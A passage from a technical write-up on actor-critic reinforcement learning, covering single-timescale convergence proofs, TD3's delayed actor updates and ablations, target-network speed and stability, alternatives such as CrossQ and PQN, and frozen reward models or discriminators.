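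Di Castro and Meir (2010), in *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm*, gave the first convergence proof of this kind. Their linear critic uses fixed features, and its step size is a constant multiple Γ_w of the actor's. A running estimate of the average reward has its own multiple, Γ_η. In the long run, the size of the policy gradient keeps returning to a level no higher than

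B₁/Γ_w + B₂/Γ_η + B₃ε

where B₁, B₂ and B₃ are constants and ε is the error that remains when the critic fits as well as its features allow. Larger multiples shrink the first two terms but make the updates noisier, and they leave the third term unchanged. Di Castro and Meir consider their bounds too loose for choosing the multiples in practice.

Di Castro and Meir also compared their single-timescale algorithm with an earlier two-timescale one on three randomly generated decision problems, averaging 100 runs for each. On one 30-state problem, the earlier algorithm used a critic step of 100/(1,000 + n^(2/3)) and an actor step of 1,000/(100,000 + n). The ratio of critic to actor step grows without limit as n increases, but it stays between 6 and 16 over the experiment's four million iterations. On the 100-state problem, it stays close to 10 throughout. The single-timescale algorithm gave the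 actor the same step size as the earlier algorithm's critic, so these two comparisons mainly test a faster actor and provide little evidence about a growing ratio. The faster actor learned more quickly at first on all three problems. It finished with a higher reward on these two and a lower one on the third. Di Castro and Meir suggest starting with a fast actor and moving gradually to separate timescales.

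Later proofs removed the leftover error by bounding the actor's and critic's errors together. Let C be the critic's average error and A the average size of the true policy gradient. A large gradient moves the critic's target quickly, and a wrong critic spoils the actor's steps, so suppose that

C ≤ c + gA and A ≤ a + hC

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives C ≤ (c + ga)/(1 − gh), provided gh < 1. *A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (2022) uses a nonlinear version of this argument, with both step sizes proportional to 1/√t.

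Slowing the actor relative to the critic reduces g. If g is proportional to the actor's relative speed and gh = 2 at equal step sizes, the bound exists only when the actor's step is less than half the critic's. At 0.45 of the critic's step, gh is 0.9 and the factor 1/(1 − gh) is 10. At a quarter of the critic's step, the factor is 2. Slowing the actor much further gains little, because the factor cannot fall below 1.

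*Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* (2022) proves that if the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's is a constant below some threshold, the errors in the estimated average reward, the critic and the actor all go to zero. *Global Optimality of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic under Continuous State-Action Space* (Chen, Duan and Zhao, 2025) proves a similar result for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In a run of T iterations, the critic's step size is 1/√T and the actor's is c/√T, with c below a threshold. The threshold depends on constants of the system that are unavailable to a model-free learner. Staying below it is only a sufficient condition, so a run above it may still converge.

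Chen and colleagues simulated small systems with two and four dimensions. Their algorithm, which updates the critic once per actor update, needed fewer samples than a double-loop algorithm, which trains the critic for many steps before each actor update.

*On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) and *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) study finite problems in which the critic stores a separate value for every state and action. The table compares how many samples the various proofs require, ignoring constants and logarithms.

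| Analysis | Setting | Step sizes | Guarantee | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale result reviewed by Panda and Bhatnagar | Samples from one trajectory | Actor-to-critic ratio goes to zero | Squared gradient below ε | ε^(−2.5) |
| *A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* | Finite states and actions | Both proportional to t^(−1/2) | Squared gradient below ε | ε^(−2) |
| *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* | Infinite states, finite actions | Constant ratio below a threshold | Squared gradient below ε | ε^(−2) |
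| Chen and colleagues | Linear quadratic regulator | Constant ratio below a threshold | Cost within ε of the best | ε^(−2) |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2025 | Finite, table of values | Both of order k^(−2/3) | Return within ε of the best | ε^(−3) |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | The same, with momentum and a buffer | Both of order k^(−1/2) | Return within ε of the best | ε^(−2) |

For the linear quadratic regulator, the distance from the best cost is at most a constant times the squared gradient, so a squared gradient of ε guarantees a distance of order ε. For the policies in the two papers by Kumar and colleagues, the distance from the best return is at most a constant times the gradient itself, so the same squared gradient guarantees only a distance of order √ε. For these policies, the older single-timescale bounds guarantee a return within 0.01 of the best after on the order of 100 million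 samples, the 2025 bound after a million, and the 2026 bound after 10,000. No algorithm can improve on the exponent in the 2026 bound.

Kumar, Dahan and colleagues achieved the last improvement by reducing the critic's variance, which they identify as the main bottleneck. They find that the actor's variance is already small enough. They add a form of momentum called STORM, which corrects the previous update for the change in parameters before reusing it. They also train the critic on random samples from a buffer that holds a fixed, most recent fraction of the history. According to their analysis, larger batches from the current policy would reduce sampling noise but not the variance caused by a changing policy, while older samples reduce both. A moderate data lag can therefore help the critic track the changing policy.

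### Making the actor the fast network

Actor-critic with a fast critic approximates policy iteration, a classical method that fully evaluates a policy, improves it and then evaluates the new one. Critic-actor, a scheme from 2023, makes the actor fast and the critic slow, so the actor nearly always chooses the action that the current critic rates highest. The critic's targets then become the reward plus the discounted value of the best-rated next action, which is the update rule of value iteration, another classical method. In early tests, critic-actor did about as well as ordinary actor-critic.

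For example, suppose a task has one state, a discount factor of 0.9, and two actions: A, which earns 1, and B, which earns nothing. The critic's initial values are 0 for A and 5 for B. Policy iteration ignores these values. It evaluates the policy "always B", finds that A would earn 1 more, and switches to A. In value iteration, the actor first chooses B because the critic wrongly ranks it above A. One sweep over both actions then sets A to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and B to 4.5, so the actor switches to A. The value of A needs another 37 sweeps to come within 0.1 of its true value, 10.

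The correction works only if the critic also updates the action that the actor avoids. If the critic learned only about chosen actions, the value of B would fall from 5 to 4.5, 4.05 and so on without ever reaching 0, and the actor would choose B forever. A fast actor thus depends heavily on exploration. With a table of values, the critic can correct each error separately, but with a neural network, correcting the value of one action also changes the values of others.

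The theory for critic-actor has also moved towards less timescale separation. Under an earlier bound, the algorithm needed about ε^(−(2+δ)) samples. This number was lowest at δ = 0, but there the two timescales merge and the guarantee of long-run stability no longer applies. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) keeps both the lower sample requirement and the stability guarantee by multiplying the faster step size by a slowly growing function. This function could be the natural logarithm, which reaches only about 14 after a million steps.

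Di Castro and Meir's paper prints the ratio in its two-timescale condition upside down. As printed, the critic would be the slow network, which describes a critic-actor method.

### Which assumptions deep off-policy methods break

Off-policy methods learn from data that other policies collected, usually earlier versions of the same actor. The table compares TD3, a widely used example, with the assumptions of Konda and Tsitsiklis.

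| Assumption | What TD3 does |
|---|---|
| The actor's step size vanishes relative to the critic's | Both networks use Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, and each critic makes two updates per actor update throughout |
| The critic is linear, and its features cover the actor's score functions | The critics are neural networks, and the actor is deterministic, so it has no score function |
| Every action has a positive probability | The actor picks one action per state, and the program adds noise to explore |
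| Data come from the current policy | A buffer supplies data from the agent's entire history |
| The critic bootstraps from its own current values | Slowly moving copies of two critics supply the targets, and TD3 uses the lower value |

Two papers partly fill some of these gaps. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* extends its proof to off-policy data by weighting each sample. *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) proves that the actor reaches a point with zero gradient when the actor and critic are both neural networks, but only for limiting equations that approximate training. Neither result covers TD3's combination of a deterministic actor, replayed data and target networks.

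Fujimoto and colleagues write that delaying the actor creates a two-timescale algorithm like those in the linear theory. By that theory's definition, however, TD3 is single-timescale, because the ratio between its actor and critic speeds never changes. The separation is also modest, and nominally smaller than in the original DDPG, where Lillicrap and colleagues gave the critic ten times the actor's learning rate. TD3 uses the same rate for both and updates the critic twice as often.

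### How TD3 delays the actor

At each environment step, TD3 does the following:

1. The actor chooses an action, the program adds random noise to it, and the buffer stores the outcome.
2. The program draws 100 stored transitions at random.
3. For each one, the target actor picks the next action, with a little noise added. The two target critics value it, and the lower value goes into the training target.
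4. Both critics take a gradient step towards the target.
5. On every d-th step, the actor takes one step that raises the first critic's value of its actions. All the target copies then move a fraction τ = 0.005 towards the current networks.

Fujimoto and colleagues use d = 2. Over a million training steps, each critic is updated a million times, and the actor and the target copies are each updated 500,000 times.

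"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" delays policy updates because an overestimating critic and a policy that acts on its errors can form a feedback loop. In the paper's tests of target networks, values diverged only when the policy was learning at the same time, which pointed to the interaction between the two networks as the cause. The paper therefore proposes delaying policy updates "until the value error is as small as possible". The delay should also prevent repeated actor updates against an almost unchanged critic and give the actor a less noisy value estimate for each update.

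Two critic updates are far too few for the critic to converge. In the one-state bootstrapping example from the lag calculation, with b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, closing 90% of the gap to the true value takes about 2,300 updates. Going from d = 1 to d = 2 reduces the settled lag from 999v to 499v, so the critic still trails the actor by hundreds of actor updates. The critic learns much faster in some states of real tasks, but d = 2 is better understood as halving the actor's speed than as waiting for an accurate critic.

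Fujimoto and colleagues expected a larger d, the number of critic updates per actor update, to control the accumulated error better. They kept d small because they trained the critics only once per environment step, to compare fairly with other algorithms, and too few actor updates "would cripple learning". At d = 10, the actor would get 100,000 updates in a million steps.

### What the ablation found

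Fujimoto and colleagues tested the delay on four simulated robots. They removed it from TD3, and separately added it to a retuned DDPG with none of TD3's other changes. The figures are average returns over the last ten evaluations of each of ten runs.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
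| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |

Within TD3, delaying policy updates raises the return by 37% on Hopper and 11% on Ant, but lowers it by 1% on HalfCheetah and 3% on Walker2d. On its own, the delay raises the return by 38% on Hopper, 4% on Walker2d and 59% on Ant, but lowers it by 10% on HalfCheetah. The 59% gain on Ant starts from a very low score. Taking the lower of two critics' values, another part of TD3, matters far more on Ant, where TD3 scores only 850 without it.

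The ablation table doesn't report how much results varied between runs. For a related measure, the best average return during training, the full TD3 has standard deviations of 859, 115, 540 and 1,000 on the four tasks. If both versions of TD3 vary that much in the ablation, the standard errors of the differences are about 384, 51, 241 and 447. The observed differences are 58, 897, 130 and 431, so only the gain on Hopper is clearly larger than chance would explain. For the difference of 431 on Ant to be twice its standard error, each version would need about 43 runs.

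Even the gain on Hopper can't be credited to a slower actor alone, because the target copies wait for the actor's turn. Removing the delay makes the actor twice as fast and also halves the target lag. Two additional runs would separate these effects:

| Run | d | τ | Actor updates per 1,000 critic updates | Half-life of the target copies, in critic updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 | 0.005 | 500 | 277 |
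| TD3 without the delay | 1 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 138 |
| Slow actor, faster copies | 2 | 0.01 | 500 | 138 |
| Fast actor, slower copies | 1 | 0.0025 | 1,000 | 277 |

If the third run matches TD3 on Hopper and the fourth does not, the gain came from slowing the actor. If the fourth matches TD3 and the third does not, the gain came from steadier targets, and a lower τ would achieve it without updating the actor less often.

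### How much of the critic's error reaches the policy

Delaying the actor is most useful when the actor depends heavily on the critic. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (Dong, Wang and Cui, 2026) analyses an algorithm that deliberately uses an outdated critic. The algorithm divides the run into stretches of T steps and estimates the policy gradient for each stretch with a critic fitted on the previous stretch.

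Because the critic lags, it is independent of the actions it helps to judge, so its errors as a baseline add only noise to the gradient. They cause bias only through the critic's value for the last state in a stretch of T steps, which replaces all later rewards. With discount factor γ, that value has an average weight of γ(1 − γ^T)/((1 − γ)T). For γ = 0.99, this is 0.99 at T = 1, 0.63 at T = 100 and 0.10 at T = 1,000. A lagging critic therefore does much less harm in an algorithm that collects long stretches than in one that relies on single steps. DDPG and TD3 are even more sensitive to the critic's errors because they update the actor directly with the critic's gradient.

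Reinforcement learning on language models can fall at either end of this range. PPO implementations commonly use generalized advantage estimation, which mixes observed rewards with the critic's predictions using a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a response and there is no discounting. For a token followed by 100 more, the final reward has a weight of λ^100, and the critic's values for the later tokens share the remaining 1 − λ^100. At λ = 0.95, the reward's weight is 0.6%, so the critic supplies nearly all the learning signal. At λ = 0.99, the reward's weight is 37%, and at λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline.

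Whether critic pretraining is worthwhile depends on these weights. With λ = 0.95 and long responses, an untrained critic would largely determine the first policy updates. Pretraining avoids this by first fitting the critic to the final rewards of responses from the frozen starting policy. With λ = 1, pretraining only reduces noise.

A pretrained critic still has to learn fast enough to keep up with the policy, because the lag builds up again once the policy changes. The critic's learning rate therefore needs to be tuned separately from the policy's. The policy's rate is often very low to keep the model close to its starting point, but that reason doesn't apply to the critic.

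### When to delay

A delay is most justified when the actor directly maximizes a bootstrapping critic, as in DDPG and TD3. In that case, d = 2 is a reasonable first setting to compare with d = 1 at the same target half-life. A large d makes sense only if the run is long enough for the actor to finish learning. When the critic is only a baseline, a delay can at most reduce noise, and larger batches may do that while giving up fewer policy updates.

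Halving the actor's learning rate instead reduces the critic's lag almost as much as d = 2 does, without changing how the target copies are updated. It also spreads the same movement over two batches, which averages out some of the noise in the actor's gradient. The delay takes less compute because it skips half of the actor's updates.

If the environment is slow but computing power is plentiful, a third possibility is to update the actor at every step and the critic several times per step, so that the actor loses no training. However, the extra critic updates reuse the same stored transitions, so they help only while the critic's error on held-out transitions keeps falling. Once that error levels off or rises, further updates fit the noise in the buffer, and the actor will learn to choose actions whose values the critic overestimates as a result.

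## Setting the speed of a target network

Delaying actor updates in TD3 also slows its target networks. A schedule can instead set the target networks' speed separately, which changes how old the critic's training targets are without changing how often the actor learns.

### Periodic copies and Polyak averages

The deep Q-network (DQN), which reached human-level scores on Atari games in 2015, has no actor. Its network Q estimates the value of every available action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A second network with older weights supplies the training target:

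y = r + γ max Q_target(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the next actions a′. After every K updates, the program copies the current weights into the target network, which then stays fixed until the next copy. DDPG instead uses Polyak averaging for the copies of its critic and actor:

target weights ← (1 − τ) · target weights + τ · current weights

y = r + γ Q_target(s′, μ_target(s′))

At τ = 0.005, the Polyak copy has a mean age of 199 updates. A periodic copy's age runs from 0 to K − 1, so K = 399 gives the same mean age. The periodic copy keeps all the noise the critic had at the moment of copying, while the Polyak copy in the earlier calculation had about 1/22 of the critic's noise variance. But the periodic copy replaces all its old weights within 399 updates of a sudden change, whereas after 399 updates the Polyak copy still gives about 14% of its weight to critics from before the change.

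With either method, a slower copy gives steadier but older targets. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of older targets on four simplified Atari games. Raising DQN's copying interval from the default 1,000 updates to 10,000 lowered a combined measure of learning speed and final score from 0.292 to 0.226. They also found that, in 97.8% of comparisons made between copies, the current network's weights were closer to the next copy's than the existing copy's were. After the next copy, the critic will therefore probably undo some of what it learned from the old one.

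### Which critic the actor follows

In DDPG and TD3, the actor follows the gradient of the current critic. The slow copy appears only in the critic's target y, so it delays the values the critic is trained to match. DQN likewise picks its actions with the current network and uses the slow copy only in the target.

To see what this separation achieves, suppose that in state s, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X, while action B gives no reward and leads to state Y. If X and Y are both worth 10 and γ = 0.99, then A is worth 10.9 and B is worth 9.9. Assume also that the critic fits its targets immediately and τ = 0.005.

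- **The reward for A falls from 1 to −1.** The new reward enters the target directly, so the current critic immediately values A at 8.9 and the actor can switch to B. If the actor followed the slow copy, it would go on preferring A for about 138 copy updates.
- **The value of X falls from 10 to 8.** A is now worth 8.92, but the target for A contains the copy's old value of X. The current critic keeps ranking A above B for about 140 copy updates, even if it already values X itself correctly.

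The actor therefore learns about immediate rewards without the copy's delay, but learns late about changes in what happens afterwards. The copy makes the target steadier but causes this delay. In TD3, which updates the copies on every second critic update, the delay lasts about 280 critic updates.

### What fast targets do to a learning policy

Fujimoto and colleagues tested three speeds on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot: τ = 1 (equivalent to no target network), τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. The target networks have mean ages of 0, 9 and 99 updates. With a fixed policy, the critic's value estimates fluctuated more at τ = 1 but converged similarly at all three speeds. When the policy also learned, using the current critic, the estimates diverged badly with fast-moving targets.

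Bootstrapping from a fresh critic therefore caused divergence on this task only when the actor was also changing in response to the critic's errors. A learning policy moves towards actions whose values the critic overestimates, and bootstrapping passes the overestimate on to earlier states. When the policy is fixed, its actions don't depend on the critic's errors, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel.

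A simple model with two actions of equal true value gives an estimate of this effect. The critic's errors on the two actions are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation e. The error averages 0 for an action chosen in advance, but 0.56e for whichever action the critic rates higher. If this happens at every step and γ = 0.99, the overestimate builds up to 99 × 0.56e, or about 56e. If averaging cuts the noise variance to 1/22 of its original value, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 4.7 and the overestimate falls to about 12e. The bias is finite in this model, but the estimates can diverge if the errors grow with them.

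The Hopper result is good evidence for a loop between actor and critic, but it comes from a single task and concerns value estimates, not returns. Fujimoto and colleagues slowed the target critic and the target actor together, so the test does not show which matters more. A fixed policy is also not always safe, as an example later in this section shows.

### Why an old copy is a poor second opinion

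Training already keeps an older version of the critic, so it seems natural to check the current one against it. Double DQN does this for discrete actions. The current network picks the next action and the target network scores it, so an error in the current network should not inflate the score.

Fujimoto and colleagues built an actor-critic version, DDQN-AC, with the target

y = r + γ Q_target(s′, μ(s′))

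Here, the current actor chooses the action and the target critic scores it. The critic still overestimated values about as much as DDPG's. Because the policy changes slowly, the current and target networks were too similar to give independent estimates.

The table compares average returns for four ways of scoring the next action. All four versions include TD3's other changes, such as the policy delay.

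| How the target scores the next action | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic's copy, no correction | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Old critic scores the current actor's choice (DDQN-AC) | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Two actor-critic pairs, each scored by the other's critic | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Lower value of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

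DDQN-AC scores 5% to 29% higher than training without a correction. It has the best result on HalfCheetah but still scores far below TD3 on the other three tasks.

In the two-action model, the old critic removes less of the overestimation bias the more its errors resemble the current critic's. Let ρ be the correlation between the two critics' errors, and assume the errors are equally large on average. When the actor picks the action that the current critic rates higher, the old critic overrates that action by ρ × 0.56e on average. Evaluating the action with the old critic would therefore remove all of the bias at ρ = 0, but removes only 5% of it at ρ = 0.95.

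An older copy's errors would be less correlated with the current network's, but the copy would also be more out of date. The two would share some errors at any age, because they have the same architecture and learned from largely the same data. Even TD3's two separately initialized critics are not fully independent, since they share a replay buffer and a training target. TD3 takes the lower of their values because the actor avoids underrated actions, which makes underestimates less likely than overestimates to spread through later updates.

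Comparing the two versions can still reveal when a target is out of date. Pleiss and colleagues calculate how far each version's target would move the current estimate. Call the movement d for the current network's target and d_old for the copy's. A stored transition scores 1 if both movements have the same direction and the copy's is no larger. Otherwise its score is

|d| / (|d| + |d − d_old|)

Suppose the copy's target would raise an estimate by 1. The score is 1 if the current network would raise the estimate by 2, 0.5 if it would raise it by 0.5, and 0.25 if it would lower it by 0.5. The program draws twice as many transitions as it needs and trains on the higher-scoring half, still using the copy's targets.

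On ten Atari games, this selection raised the median peak score by 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 99%, and took 3% more time. Doubling the batch without selecting made little difference. In the simplified games, choosing the lowest scores instead cut performance by 72%, so the gain came from agreement between the two networks. The selection also made the copying interval matter less. When the interval was ten times longer, the performance measure fell only from 0.420 to 0.411.

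Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks can agree because both are wrong in the same direction. The score detects stale targets, but it is not an independent check on whether the critic overestimates the policy's value.

### When a frozen copy makes learning stable

Lee and He proved that temporal-difference (TD) learning, or training on bootstrapped targets, converges with an averaged target, but only for a linear critic and a fixed policy. In their proof, the target network moves toward the critic by a fraction that shrinks along with the critic's learning rate, whereas DDPG and TD3 keep this fraction, τ, constant. The proof also requires independent samples from the policy being evaluated.

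Ordinary TD learning already converges under these conditions, so the theorem shows that the copy does not prevent convergence, but not that it is necessary. In Lee and He's simulations of a ten-state problem, the version with an averaged target learned more slowly at first but later had smaller and less variable errors. They chose the settings by trial and error.

Their analysis of periodic copying gives an upper bound on the error that shrinks by a factor of γ per copy if the critic fits each copy's targets perfectly. At γ = 0.99, about 230 copies are therefore enough to remove 90% of the initial error, though some tasks need far fewer. If each fit takes 1,000 updates, 230 copies take 230,000 updates.

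Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, study the harder case in which the data come from a different policy and the critic may be nonlinear. Let an exact refit to the copy's targets multiply the distance to the solution by at most F, and let one ordinary TD update multiply it by at most T. The lowest and highest curvatures of the critic's loss are μ and M, and the learning rate is α. Periodic copying is then stable if three conditions hold:

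- F is below 1, so an exact refit always brings the critic closer to the solution.
- The learning rate stays constant, above 0 and below 2/(μ + M).
- The number of updates between copies satisfies K > 1 + log((1 − F)/(T + F)) / log(1 − αμ).

The average error then shrinks with every copy until it reaches a level set by the noise. A lower learning rate reduces that level. With F = 0.85, T = 1.5 and α = 0.1, the values in an illustration by Fellows and colleagues, the interval K must be at least 28 if the lowest curvature is 1 and at least 275 if it is 0.1, so flatter directions in the loss need longer intervals. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the required interval, from 28 to 55 in the first case. If the learning rate falls towards zero while K stays the same, the copy eventually gives no protection, because the critic barely moves between copies.

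A linear critic with two weights shows the mechanism. All rewards are zero, so both weights should be 0. If the copy has weights u and v, an exact refit gives 1.2u − v for the first weight and u − 0.4v for the second. With repeated exact refits, the weights swing around 0 and the error shrinks by about 28% per refit in the long run. The theorem requires the error to shrink at every refit, but in a linear problem shrinking in the long run is enough. The loss is ten times more curved in the first weight than in the second, so each gradient update closes 50% of the first weight's gap to its refitted value and only 5% of the second's.

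| Updates between copies, K | Long-run change in the error per copy | Updates needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.024 | Diverges |
| 5 | × 1.017 | Diverges |
| 10 | × 0.963 | 600 |
| 20 | × 0.874 | 340 |
| 50 | × 0.757 | 410 |
| 100 | × 0.724 | 710 |
| 500 | × 0.721 | 3,500 |

Without a frozen copy (K = 1), the first weight keeps growing because its target depends on its own latest value, and the second weight changes too slowly to correct it. Lowering the learning rate tenfold only slows the divergence to about 0.16% per update. With K of 7 or more, the second weight has enough updates to make the correction before the target changes. Beyond about 20 updates, most of the extra training adds little because the weights already nearly fit the old target.

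Fellows and colleagues saw the same pattern in Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make TD learning diverge. The fixed policy under evaluation always moves to one state and stays there, but the training data cover all states equally. At a learning rate of 0.01, the critic diverged when the target was updated frequently, with K = 1 and, more slowly, with K = 5 and K = 10. It converged with K of 500 or more.

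A target network cannot help if F is above 1. Suppose a critic has a single weight w, values state 1 at w and state 2 at 2w, and trains only on moves from state 1 to state 2, with no reward. An exact refit sets w to 2γ times the target network's weight, so at γ = 0.99 every refit nearly doubles the error. A longer interval between target updates delays this growth but does not stop it.

These results concern a fixed policy, so they don't explain the Hopper experiment, in which a fixed policy converged even at τ = 1. A learning policy adds feedback that the theorems leave out. In Q-learning, the method behind DQN, the policy changes with the estimates, and according to *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026), the usual theory for constant learning rates still does not fully explain why target updates stabilize it. The formulas therefore show whether to raise or lower K when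 the learning rate or the curvature changes, but they cannot give a safe value for a deep network.

### Training without a target network

Deleting the target network from an existing algorithm usually fails. Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) found in *CrossNorm* that DDPG without a target network learned none of four simulated-robot tasks. Methods that work without one change the critic's architecture so that bootstrapping from its current estimates is less likely to destabilize training.

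One such change is layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread for each input. In the 2019 tests, DDPG with LayerNorm trained stably without a target network, but it performed worse on average than with one. CrossNorm, which normalizes with statistics from both stored actions and the current policy's actions, improved on standard DDPG in all four tasks. When Bhatt and colleagues trained DDPG on a fixed set of stored transitions, subtracting the mean was enough to prevent divergence.

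*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea further, starting from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm similar to TD3 whose actor picks actions at random from a learned distribution. CrossQ removes the target network and adds batch normalization (BatchNorm), which rescales each unit's output using its mean and spread across a batch. Stored actions and the current policy's next actions have different statistics, so CrossQ passes both through the critic in one combined batch.

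The comparison covers CrossQ and two strong SAC variants, REDQ and DroQ, on six simulated-robot tasks. CrossQ makes one critic update per environment step, while REDQ and DroQ make 20. By the end of training, CrossQ matched or beat both on every task, with a clear lead on the two humanoid tasks. On Humanoid it took 35 minutes, compared with 138 for each of the others.

Removing the target network helped CrossQ mainly by allowing BatchNorm to work, and less by making the targets fresher. To test the target network separately, Bhatt and colleagues used a critic with bounded activation functions, which trains without diverging whether or not it has a target network. Removing the target network then gave only a small improvement. With BatchNorm and a target network, the agent learned nothing on half of the tasks. It performed best with BatchNorm and no target network.

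CrossQ also has wider critics and updates them three times per actor update, so it still slows the actor. Returning to one critic update per actor update had very little effect except on Ant. CrossQ's value estimates were generally more biased than REDQ's, but its returns were as good or better, so a larger overestimate does not necessarily mean a worse policy.

*Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that the original CrossQ can be difficult to tune on the DeepMind Control tasks. Adding weight normalization made training more stable and allowed more critic updates per environment step.

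In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) remove both the target network and the large replay buffer. Their method, PQN, trains a DQN-like network with LayerNorm on fresh experience from many parallel copies of the environment. They prove that TD learning converges when the normalized network is sufficiently wide and large weights are penalized, even when the data come from another policy.

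The example with values w and 2w shows why normalization can work where a target network fails. The second state's feature is twice the first's, so each update to w raises the target more than the estimate. If both features have size 1, a TD update multiplies w by 1 − α(1 − γ), which is below 1. In the proof, LayerNorm limits the size of the features in a similar way, whatever policy produced the data. The penalty removes the remaining instability in the last layer.

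However, the penalty can change the solution. A strong one pulls the value estimates towards zero, whereas Lee and He's averaged copy leaves the solution of TD learning unchanged. Gallici and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty sparingly. They needed it only for Baird's counterexample, and even there most of the stabilising effect came from LayerNorm.

PQN outperformed PPO on ten Atari games and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. Across all 57 games, it reached the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, about 50 times faster. Rainbow needed somewhat less experience. PQN reached human level on 40 games, and most of the games where it did worst require difficult exploration. On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, PQN scored 16% and PPO scored 15.3%.

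These results show that a target network is not essential, but they do not isolate the effect of removing it, because PQN also uses a parameter λ to mix longer stretches of observed rewards into its targets. In the one-state example from the lag calculation, with γ = 0.99 and sufficiently long stretches, each update at PQN's best setting of λ = 0.65 closes 2.8% of the gap that a critic with true returns would close, instead of 1%. The critic's settled lag falls from 999v to about 360v. In the Atari tests, λ = 0.65 clearly beat λ = 0, which uses only one observed reward.

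Gallici and colleagues tested the effect of the replay buffer separately. On Atari, a version of PQN with a buffer of one million transitions reached the same final performance but took about six times as long, probably because reading such a large buffer is slow. The extra data lag therefore neither improved nor harmed the final result in this setting.

Later papers have not settled on one approach. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which proposes a new image-processing network for Atari agents, describes PQN's combination of LayerNorm and parallel environments as stable without a target network. Pleiss and colleagues (2026) still call target networks the de facto standard for algorithms that learn values.

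For an existing DDPG, TD3 or SAC system, keeping the target network and tuning τ is a smaller change than removing the network. Removal makes more sense in a new design, or where slow targets clearly limit learning, and it should be combined with normalization and retuning of the other hyperparameters. Just setting τ = 1 in the existing code tests removal without either of these.

### Averaged generator weights

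Image-generation code often also keeps a Polyak average of the generator's weights. It uses the same formula as a target network, and configuration files may call both "EMA", for exponential moving average. But the averaged generator is normally used to produce images for evaluation and release. The discriminator trains on images from the current generator, which also receives the gradients. Deleting the average would not change training, so the speed of the average has no effect on parameter lag, target lag or data lag.

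Averaging the generator's weights can, however, hide instability from anyone who looks only at the evaluation scores. In the unpenalized Dirac-GAN, the generator oscillates between −1 and 1 around the correct value of 0. If a full cycle takes 1,000 updates and the average has a mean age of 10,000 updates, the averaged generator eventually stays within about 0.016 of 0, so its output looks almost perfect even though the current generator is still oscillating.

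An auditor should compute FID for both the current and the averaged weights. A large gap between the two scores means that averaging is removing a lot of movement in the weights, which may be ordinary noise or an oscillation between generator and discriminator. The auditor should also check where the code uses the average. If the averaged generator supplies samples to the discriminator, or if training restarts from its weights, the speed at which the average follows the current weights affects training.

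## Deciding when to freeze the judge, refresh it or train it on old outputs

Slow target networks delay a critic that is still learning. Freezing the judge takes this parameter lag to its extreme by stopping the learning. Developers often train language models this way. A reward model, trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, stays fixed while the policy learns to produce responses that it scores highly. Developers can instead refit the judge at intervals or update it alongside the policy, but they must then decide how many old outputs to keep in its training data.

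### The Helvetica scenario

Goodfellow and colleagues called mode collapse against an unchanged discriminator "the Helvetica scenario." Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, while the generator produces 60% cats and 40% dogs. A fully fitted discriminator scores cats at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6) = 0.45 and dogs at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. To match the real images, the generator needs to turn only a sixth of its cats into dogs. But if the discriminator stops learning, a dog still scores 0.56 when dogs make up 80% or 100% of the output. The generator then gets its highest average score by making only dogs, or only the one dog picture that scores best.

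Refitting the discriminator after this collapse gives cats a score of 1 and dogs 0.33, so the generator shifts back towards producing cats. If the discriminator then stays frozen for just as long, the generator overshoots and produces too many cats.

The collapse happens because a frozen judge scores each sample on its own, so its scores do not fall as near-copies accumulate. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) uses rewards that depend on a whole set of generated images. The current model regenerates this reference set at intervals, and an interval of 10 steps gave the best final images. Longer intervals let the set fall behind the model, and shorter ones required more computation. Quality still declined after its peak. The paper attributes this to the model adapting to the 50-step image generation used in training, while evaluation used 250 steps. Refreshing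 the reference set cannot correct that mismatch.

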